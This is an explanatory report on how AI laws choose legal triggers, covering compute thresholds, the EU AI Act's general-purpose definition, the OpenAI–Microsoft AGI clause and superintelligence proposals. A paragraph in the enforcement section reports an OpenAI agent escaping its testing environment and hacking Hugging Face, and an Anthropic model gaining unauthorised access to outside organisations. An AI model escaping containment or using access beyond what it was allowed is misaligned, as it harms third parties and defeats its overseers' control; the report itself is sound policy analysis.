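# AI rules that do not require deciding whether a system is general

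## What is a legal trigger, and why avoid asking whether an AI system is general?

A legal trigger is the fact that brings a system, a company or an activity within a rule. Much of the law on artificial intelligence (AI) dates from the 2020s, when companies began to sell models like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Older AI products mostly did one job each, such as filtering spam, but the newer models can write software, summarise a contract and translate a letter. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the newer models had to say which ones they meant. The European Union's AI Act partly uses breadth as a trigger, with a category for models that show "significant generality". California's 2025 law on frontier models (models at or near the most capable of their time), SB 53, uses the number of calculations that went into training.

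### Triggers and duties

A trigger is separate from the duties that follow from it. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a US bank with $250 billion or more in total assets counts as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve then supervises it more strictly. Congress could change either the $250 billion trigger or the stricter supervision without changing the other.

A trigger does not have to be a number. In US drug law, federal officials place a substance on one of five schedules after judging its potential for abuse and its medical value, and the rules on prescribing and record-keeping depend on the schedule. The judgement can be hard, but officials make it once, and pharmacists then only have to check the list.

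AI rules draw their triggers from five families:

- Generality or human-level status. Generality is the breadth of different tasks a system can do competently. Human-level status is the property of matching or exceeding people across most tasks, which is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). A model can be very broad and still fall well short of people on much of what it does.
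- Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, for instance, of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. California's line is 10^26 of them, a hundred million billion billion. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed. The law counts the total, however long the training takes.)
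- Dangerous capability, a specific ability that could cause severe harm, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to volunteer their models for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", which help to decide which models it covers, as Burg and Worcester (2026), in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, reported.
- Deployment context, the setting and purpose in which someone uses a system. The same model might carry no special duties when it drafts a birthday poem and many when it ranks job applicants.
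- The company or the activity. The fact that matters here could be a developer's revenue, its research spending or something it does. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. That would be an activity trigger, though it is not yet law.

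Lawmakers can also combine triggers. SB 53 uses training compute and company revenue, and most of its duties apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### Thresholds and their errors

Most of these triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, gives the fullest account of how thresholds work in AI law. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. It sorts the options for AI into four kinds and gives a precedent for each from another field.

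| What the threshold measures | Possible AI version | Precedent outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping workplace injury logs |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Clean Air Act permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
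| The impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU scrutiny for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

Generality is not in the table, but all four kinds still depend on it. Each picks out some *foundation models* from the rest, and Bommasani and colleagues describe foundation models as a class of general-purpose technologies. Someone has therefore already decided, at least roughly, whether a system is general before any of the thresholds applies.

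Thresholds have two problems. First, most risks rise gradually, but a threshold takes effect at a single point, so a bank with $249 billion in assets escapes scrutiny that a nearly identical bank with $251 billion receives. Second, the number is usually an easily measured proxy for what lawmakers care about. For example, lawmakers count training operations because models that took more of them have tended to be more capable, and more capable models may do more harm.

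A proxy is over-inclusive when it catches systems or companies the rule was not meant to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses ones the rule was meant to cover. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, gives an example of each from SB 53. Airbnb makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Suppose Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen, or trains it a little further, for customer service. If the law adds Alibaba's original training compute to Airbnb's, a home-rental company might technically qualify as a frontier developer. If the law does not add the two, it could be under-inclusive, because firms such as Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, could fine-tune powerful models that others have released and offer near-frontier abilities with little oversight. The article suggests counting the cumulative compute but narrowing the definition of a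 developer.

Bommasani and colleagues accept that some error is unavoidable and advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to spare start-ups, headcount or revenue is a sensible measure. If the aim is to prevent misuse of a particular ability, test results for that ability fit better. If the worry is large-scale disruption, the number and kind of users matter most. For frontier AI, they caution against ordinary measures of company size. They would use training compute only as a quick first filter, if at all. They consider tests of risk and measures of real-world impact promising but hard to put into practice. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace both the measure and its threshold as the technology changes.

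### Why generality makes an awkward legal fact

Generality comes in degrees. A 2023 Google DeepMind framework sorted systems into "narrow" and "general". According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to treating generality as a binary and proposed five levels. The highest level is a system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

The fact that generality comes in degrees would not by itself rule it out as a legal trigger. Bank assets also come in degrees, and Congress set a threshold for them. But assets are measured in dollars, and generality has no agreed unit of measurement.

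*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to supply a unit for AI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten areas, based on a standard psychological model of human intelligence, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. Each area counts for 10 percent of the total score. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57 percent, but its results were very uneven. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Newer models would score differently, but a law that depended on generality would still need a way to decide whether a system like GPT-5 counts as general, and the individual scores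 do not provide one.

The overall score does not settle the question either, because it depends on how the ten parts are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines the published GPT-5 results under several rules. A plain average, which lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, gives 58 percent (a point above the original table). A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, penalizes weak areas more and gives 16 percent. A harmonic mean penalizes them more still and gives 0. Fourati's preferred measure averages over the range of rules between the plain and harmonic means and gives 24 percent.

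Even the 16 percent figure depends heavily on how Fourati handled a zero. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with 10^-6. A number a thousand times smaller would have lowered the result from 16 percent to about 8. Every rule that separates GPT-5 from its predecessor GPT-4 puts GPT-5 ahead, so the ranking is much steadier than the level, but a threshold depends on the level.

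Human-level status has the same problem, and it also requires someone to choose which humans to compare the system with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and that there is no standard set of tasks on which to compare them with a machine. The choice of definition can also determine whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems already are AGI, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against six positions on what AGI is. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, on psychological testing and on the speed of learning new skills did not. The economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour,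 and the sixth position does not allow a yes-or-no answer. One author did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution, but the disagreement among the definitions is harder to dismiss.

The dispute has continued as the models have improved. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts. If a law's trigger had been AGI, the regulator would have had to decide which of them was right before knowing whether any duties applied.

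Courts can apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", but they mostly do so after a particular accident. A developer that must prepare a safety plan before training a model needs to know in advance whether the model counts as general. A legislature could settle what the law covers by choosing a test and a passing score, much as Congress picked $250 billion, but that would not make the score a good guide to danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous abilities in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks, so a rule based on breadth would miss it.

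### Three tests and a fourth question

California law sets a standard for assessing triggers. Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's public comment page, requires the Department to review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and annually after that. The Department can only recommend changes to these definitions. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly bill analysis.

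The Department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of interested parties. It must also weigh three practical matters, which work as tests for any trigger:

1. Can a company tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, whether the rule will cover it?
2. Is coverage simple to determine?
3. Can someone other than the developer verify it?

These are factors to weigh, with earlier and simpler answers preferred "if possible", so a definition can do badly on one factor and still be acceptable. The factors closely follow three considerations in the California report, where Bommasani and colleagues explain the reasoning.

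Advance knowledge matters because a company that learns late that a rule applies has less time to prepare, and some duties no longer make sense by then. For example, a rule about the care a developer takes in choosing training data is of little use if the developer discovers after release that the rule applied. The facts that could serve as triggers become available at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training, since it has to budget for the computers, but test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after release.

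A rule's simplicity depends partly on whether people agree on how to measure what it relies on. Bommasani and colleagues warn that disputes over measurement may stall putting a rule into practice. Fourati's four answers for GPT-5 suggest what such a dispute would look like.

Outside verification guards against companies quietly deciding that a rule does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning of "null compliance", which can arise when each company alone judges whether it is covered. If a company files nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

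A trigger that does well on one of these tests can do worse on another. Training compute is very easy to know in advance but harder to verify. A data-centre operator could in principle check a developer's figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on numbers that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Capability results are easier to verify, since outsiders with access to the model can rerun the tests, but nobody can run them before the model exists. For generality, the amount of notice depends on how precise the test is. A company knows from the start whether it is building an all-purpose chatbot or a program that reads X-rays, so a crude test of breadth gives plenty of notice, but a test that needs a precise level of breadth gives almost none.

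A trigger could pass all three tests and still be useless. For example, a rule covering every AI company founded on a Tuesday would be predictable, simple and easy to check against public records, but the day a company was founded is unrelated to risk. LawAI, a legal research institute that commented on a draft of the California report, proposed that a definition should track risk and resist circumvention, as well as being clear and flexible.

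Unknown risks are especially hard to track, and developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, sometimes only after the public has it. A fourth question about any trigger is therefore how it applies to a model that turns out to have an ability nobody predicted. A trigger based on listed dangerous capabilities looks weak here, because somebody has to think of a danger before they can list it or test for it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes this argument against relying on capability tests and prefers compute, which requires no guess about what a model will be able to do. However, a compute trigger does not cover any model below the threshold, whatever that model can do.

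To address unforeseen harms, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting incidents that damage life, property or finances. Defining reportable events by the damage lets regulators learn of a new danger without predicting abilities or naming the danger in advance, although some of the damage has usually happened by then.

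## How does the EU decide that a model is general-purpose?

The EU's AI Act is the main law under which duties depend on a model's breadth. A company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have extra duties for "systemic risk" if a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the model is general-purpose.

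### The definition in Article 3(63)

Article 3(63) of the Act has three main elements. The first is that the model "displays significant generality", but the Act sets no scale or minimum for this.

The second is that the model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This mostly spells out what generality means, but "competently" adds a requirement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a sound-effects model that can also produce speech, but the speech does not stay consistent over a brief conversation. The Commission does not count speech among the tasks that model performs competently. The definition does not compare the model with people, so competence does not mean human level, and the EU does not have to choose which people to use for comparison.

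The third element is that companies can build the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications", whether or not any have done so. This probably excludes very little, since even a narrow transcription model could go into captioning software, a phone system and a hearing aid. But it helps explain the duties the Act places on model providers, because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model has its own obligations under the Act and cannot meet them without knowing what the model can do.

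The article also mentions training on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, such as the next word. The word "including" introduces this passage, so self-supervision is only an example, and models trained in other ways can qualify. It makes no difference whether a company offers the model online, as a download or inside an app. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

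The definition has so far been flexible enough to cover new kinds of product. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which take actions as well as producing answers. The European Commission says on its help desk for companies that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model, so the rules for those models apply to agents too.

### From breadth to a number

A developer could read the definition in Article 3(63) and still not know whether its model qualifies as general-purpose. The Commission accepts that the definition contains no specific criteria. It rejected a list of required tasks as unfeasible because these models have too many uses, and it also rejected test scores. In April 2025 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, published a draft for comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which called benchmarks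 "too immature" to be a reliable basis for classifying models.

The Office started instead from recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Under the recital, a model is treated as having significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a large amount of data. The recital does not specify how much data is "large". Training compute avoids this problem because it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so one number can stand for both.

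The Office estimated that training a billion-parameter model for text or images typically takes about 10^22 FLOP. It proposed to presume that a text or image model was general-purpose if its training used more compute than that, and that it was not if its training used less. Contrary evidence could overturn either presumption.

In the final guidelines of July 2025, the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, to more than 10^23 FLOP. It also changed the list of outputs, so a model must now generate either language (as text or speech) or images or video from text. The presumption became an "indicative criterion", which the Commission describes on its question-and-answer page as "not an absolute rule".

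The Commission gave an odd explanation for the tenfold rise. The draft had relied partly on example models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later set these aside because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of the models that should be in scope. This is a reason about who should have the duties, not evidence that a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^22 FLOP can do fewer things than the Office had assumed in April.

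The new number also fits the recital only loosely. To justify it, the Commission estimated the compute used to train eight widely used models, which it did not name. The largest has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and leaves it below the threshold. The smallest has only 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital's billion, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and puts it above the threshold. This may be the right result for the smallest model, since extra training data can make up for small size. But the largest model seems to fit the recital's description and still falls below the threshold.

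The list of outputs is also a proxy for breadth. A model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The Commission accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual output for many purposes.

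### Narrow models above the line and general ones below it

A model that meets the criterion is "exceptionally" not general-purpose if it lacks breadth, and the reverse exception applies to a model that misses the criterion but has breadth. The European Commission illustrates this with hypothetical models, nearly all trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the criterion's threshold.

| Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
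|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Speech transcription | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Speech from text | Yes | No, on the same condition |
| Increasing the resolution of images | Yes | No, on the same condition |
| Music from text prompts and lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics count as speech | No, on the same condition |
| Chess or video games | No, wrong type of output | No |
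| Weather or physical systems | No, wrong type of output | No |

The weather and chess models are excluded without the exception because they do not produce any of the listed outputs. The transcription model writes text, so it meets the criterion and is excluded only under the exception, because it is narrow.

The image example does not quite fit the Commission's wording, though this does not change the result. The criterion refers to images made from text, but a program that sharpens photographs starts from another image. The April draft used the same example and covered any model that could generate images, so the example is probably left over from that draft.

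The Commission treats making music as a narrow set of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its reasoning about picture generators. It treats those as potentially general because they produce a wide range of outputs, which suit many tasks. A music generator could also produce a wide range of outputs, from advertising jingles to film scores, and recital 99 of the Act lists audio alongside images and video as flexible content. Whether a model's range is wide depends on how finely someone divides its work into tasks, and the guidelines contain no method for doing that.

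Models that only write code raise the same difficulty, and for them it matters more. In April 2025 the EU AI Office gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might not count as general-purpose, because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The Commission dropped that example from the final guidelines and added a footnote that counts code as text. A pure coding model above the compute threshold therefore meets the criterion, but its developer has no official example showing whether the Commission still considers coding narrow. It is not obvious that coding is one task, since people can write code to build a game, audit a bank's software or analyse a clinical trial.

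The Commission gives a rule for general models below the compute threshold but no example of one. Its only example below the threshold is a language model trained with 10^22 FLOP that cannot do a wide range of tasks, which is an easy case. The 3.8-billion-parameter model just under the threshold would have been a more useful example.

### Is this still a test of generality?

The legal test is whether a model is general. The compute figure and the list of outputs in the Commission's guidelines are only evidence of that, so a model that meets both criteria can be exempt if its abilities are narrow, and one that doesn't can still be covered if its abilities are broad. The guidelines do not bind companies, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the definition in Article 3(63), which contains no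 compute figure.

Most developers will never have to think about breadth. When the guidelines came out, a Commission spokesperson called the criterion fairly straightforward and easy for companies to check, according to the technology news site The Stack. By then the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be. Nobody seems to have published a newer count, but companies have released more models since, so the total can only have grown. For nearly all of them, a compute estimate and a look at the output will be enough to decide whether the model is general-purpose.

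The EU therefore has a compute-and-output test for ordinary models and a generality test for unusual ones. This division seems reasonable, but the two exceptions are unlikely to work equally well. A company with a large transcription model has an incentive to claim that its model is too narrow, while a company with a small, versatile model below the compute threshold has an incentive to say nothing, so the AI Office would probably have to find that model itself. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

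### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies. Its spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026). Such requests come before any formal investigation and need not lead to one.

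In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, infers from the requests that the Office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, which suggests that the Office also wrote to companies whose models are general-purpose but not among the most advanced. If so, the Office is using the broader category in practice.

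The best-known dispute so far concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One possible argument against applying it is that both incidents happened during testing, and the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models that a company is still using only for development. That argument would depend on whether the models were already on the market, not on how general they are.

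No company seems to have publicly contested the classification of its model as general-purpose. This is only weak evidence that the test works, because the main models from OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly general, and the test is hardest to apply to specialised and small models. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

Some disagreements may be private. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. CADE also reports complaints from companies that the technical distinctions behind the rules are hard to interpret.

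### Notice, simplicity and verification

Most developers can tell early how the EU's test will classify their model. They know what type of output they are building for, and they can estimate compute before training ends. Developers of specialised models also know early that their models are specialised. Developers have the least notice when a model below the compute threshold is unexpectedly versatile, because they can learn this only by testing the finished model.

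The criterion is simple, but the exceptions are complicated. The Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases, and it has set no minimum number of tasks or standard of competence. It has said it may use benchmarks for this in future. For now, a developer who wants to rely on an exception has a handful of examples to argue from.

The test's weakest point is that outsiders must rely on the developer for the compute figure, although anyone with access to a model can see whether it writes text. The developer may estimate compute by any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent. A model reported at 8 × 10^22 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^23, just over the 10^23 threshold. The Commission can check far more than the public can, because it can now demand information and evaluate models itself.

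But the Commission first has to know which models to ask about. The Act requires developers to notify it of systemic-risk models but not of other general-purpose models. An outsider could look for the training-data summary that developers of general-purpose models must publish, but a missing summary may mean only that the company has decided its model is not general-purpose. Lucas Wright and colleagues named the same problem "null compliance" in a 2024 study of New York City's law on hiring software. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that even larger providers, which are plainly covered, had hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

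A newly discovered ability changes a model's status only if it widens the range of tasks the model can perform. If a small language model turns out to handle far more tasks than its developer expected, it can count as general-purpose under the exception for general models below the threshold. A specialised model that proves dangerous within its own field stays outside the category, because the definition depends on the range of a model's abilities rather than the harm it can cause.

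### Definitions in other countries

Few other governments have tried to do what the EU has done. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer of their own, including Japan, India, Brazil and the UK. It found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals that dealt with general-purpose AI in some way, and 58 percent of these did not define it.

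They found 52 definitions across 17 of the 20 jurisdictions; South Africa, Peru and Switzerland had none. Just over two thirds of the definitions do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Many define "generative AI" by the content it produces, such as text or images. The EU's criterion also lists types of output, but it adds a compute threshold and allows exceptions based on a model's breadth.

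In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions, a developer has to work out whether its model fits a written description or produces a listed type of content. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold and let officials designate a model. None of the four Korean definitions mentions variety of tasks, so the EU is the only one of the 17 that combines a definition based on breadth with a numerical threshold.

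The study also scores the EU's definitions as the most complete, the only ones to cover all six features the researchers looked for, such as scale and variety of tasks. That result deserves little weight, because the researchers acknowledge that they drew those features partly from the AI Act. They also chose the countries deliberately and left out the US and China, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole.

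Of the 20 binding instruments in the study, only five define general-purpose AI or something like it, while nearly half of the non-binding ones do. Schwab and colleagues see this as a mismatch, because governments are most precise where precision has the least effect. In some cases, though, the law may not need a definition. A 2026 Brazilian electoral resolution, for example, puts duties on whoever distributes synthetic campaign material. Such a rule can apply without a test for generality, since a fake video of a candidate misleads voters just as much whether the program that made it has many uses or only one.

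## Has anyone made a rule turn on AGI or superintelligence?

Microsoft and OpenAI did, in a contract. From 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, and billions of dollars came to be at stake. In public law, the best-known proposals use the word "superintelligence" for what they are meant to prevent, but they mostly rely on training compute to determine whom they cover.

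### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A year later, Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Under their arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

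The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It repeats the charter's definition almost word for word, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). "Most" work in that definition could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and the choice would affect whether a system that outperforms programmers and lawyers but cannot lift a patient or fix a pipe qualifies as AGI. The definition also doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, or how long it must work without help to count as highly autonomous.

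OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access by deciding that AGI had arrived. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

By 2023 the two companies had reportedly added a financial test. Under an unpublished agreement from that year, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the comparison with human workers, so a system might have had to pass both. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

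Profit is a poor proxy for human-level ability, though it is much easier to measure. A company could make $100 billion from advertising around a fairly ordinary chatbot, and a system that outperformed every living scientist might earn nothing if its developer kept it in the lab. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI could perhaps have declared AGI based on a sales forecast, which Microsoft could have disputed.

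The clause caused tension as the technology improved and the sums grew. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early to end or change Microsoft's rights (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" (The Decoder).

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement that required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) did not name the panel's members or describe the evidence they would use. The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so the most valuable part of the licence no longer depended on the panel. Four other terms still depended on AGI. Six months later the companies amended the deal again, and the statement from OpenAI (2026) does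 not mention AGI.

| What depended on AGI in October 2025 | What the companies announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence was exclusive, and only its Azure cloud could offer OpenAI's models to developers, until AGI | The licence is non-exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud |
| OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI | Payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap |
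| Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Nothing announced |
| If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself, its models had to stay within compute thresholds until OpenAI declared AGI | Nothing announced |

Willison takes the words about technology progress to mean the end of the AGI clause, "as far as I can tell", and The Decoder reported without qualification that the clause was gone. The companies' statements support this for exclusivity and revenue, but the companies have not said whether it is also true for the research methods and the compute thresholds. The old terms could survive in the unpublished contract, although there would be little reason to keep an expert panel for them.

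It is also unclear whether the panel would have defined AGI by the 2019 wording, the $100 billion test or some combination of the two. A joint statement in February 2026 said the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" but did not quote it (OpenAI, 2026).

The companies tried to fix the trigger by adding a number and then a judge. They eventually replaced it with a date, at least for the revenue payments. A date passes all three workability tests, since everyone knows in advance when 2030 begins. It suits a contract that divides money between two firms, but it would not work for a safety law, because the danger such a law addresses will not arrive on a fixed day.

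The expert panel would also work poorly in a safety law. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, since verification would have ended its payments to Microsoft, and the panel was a check on early declarations. A developer that faced new legal duties upon reaching AGI would prefer never to declare it, so a panel that can only review declarations would have nothing to review.

### Superintelligence in a bill and in a petition

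The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines superintelligence as AI that operates autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments and matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks. Under the definition, the AI must also have the potential to modify its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

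A regulator could gather evidence on autonomy by giving a system long assignments and recording how often people had to step in. Comparing the system with people would require a list of domains, a sample of people and a decision about what counts as "most", but the definition supplies none of these. The part about self-modification is the hardest to disprove because it depends on what a system could potentially do, and a developer can run a thousand tests without incident and still not rule that out.

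The bill avoids most of these difficulties because a developer's duties do not depend on the definition of superintelligence. Companies would have to submit "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also have to watch for superintelligence, and the department would have to give Congress options for preventing or managing it, up to nationalization. A vague definition does less damage there because officials can warn Congress that superintelligence seems close without first proving that a particular model meets every element of the definition.

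The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

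The statement sets a far higher bar than the bill. A system that equalled people at most tasks could be superintelligent under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, if it also met the other two elements, but fall far short of the statement's. If Congress enacted a ban using the bill's definition, it could prohibit a very different set of systems from the one the signatories had in mind.

However well it is worded, a ban on development has to stop a project before the system exists, when there is nothing to test. The evidence would have to be a forecast of what a planned model will be able to do, because proof that a system outperforms all humans could come only after the ban had failed.

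### Two attempts at a measurement

The Google DeepMind framework that sorted systems into narrow and general also graded their performance. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues used five grades above "no AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
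- Virtuoso: at or above the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Skilled" here means people who have the skill in question, so a translation system is compared only with people who can translate. Morris and colleagues graded narrow and general systems separately. They rated the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT in 2023 as general but only "emerging". They thought no system had yet reached "competent" AGI.

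Percentiles specify which humans to compare a system with, and the scale lets a lawmaker pick a level instead of arguing about a single threshold. But Morris and colleagues did not supply a set of tasks for measuring performance. They discussed what a benchmark should look like and left building one to others. A legislature that chose "competent AGI" as a trigger in 2023 would have had a well-defined threshold but no test for whether a system met it.

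Hendrycks and colleagues published a test for AGI in 2025, on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Its ten areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities tend to go together in people. The test weights the areas equally to reward breadth.

Equal weights are easy to understand but hard to justify. Speed counts for as much as reasoning, yet nothing in the psychological model implies that the two matter equally to an employer, let alone to a safety regulator. Changing one weight moves the result noticeably. GPT-5's score would rise to about 61 percent if mathematics, where it had full marks, counted double, and fall to about 52 percent if long-term memory storage, where it had zero, counted double. A company close to a legal threshold, such as 55 percent, would have good reason to lobby over the weights.

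A system can also have a high total score despite a disabling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage, and so would in effect have amnesia. Fourati proposed the alternative averages to address this problem.

A more basic objection to using the test in law is that its structure comes from human minds, in which abilities tend to rise and fall together. Someone with an excellent vocabulary probably reasons fairly well too, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a modest set of tests. GPT-5's scores of ten and zero show that inferring one ability from another is much less safe for AI. The test may still usefully describe a model's strengths and gaps, but the total score would be a weak basis for predicting what the model can do outside the test.

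### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to search for the right definition of AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no capability threshold will set off sudden effects on the world. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, where a test is an unmistakable event that immediately changes a country's strategic position. Declaring that a system is AGI would change nothing by itself, because companies and institutions would still have to work out how to use it, which Narayanan and Kapoor think takes decades.

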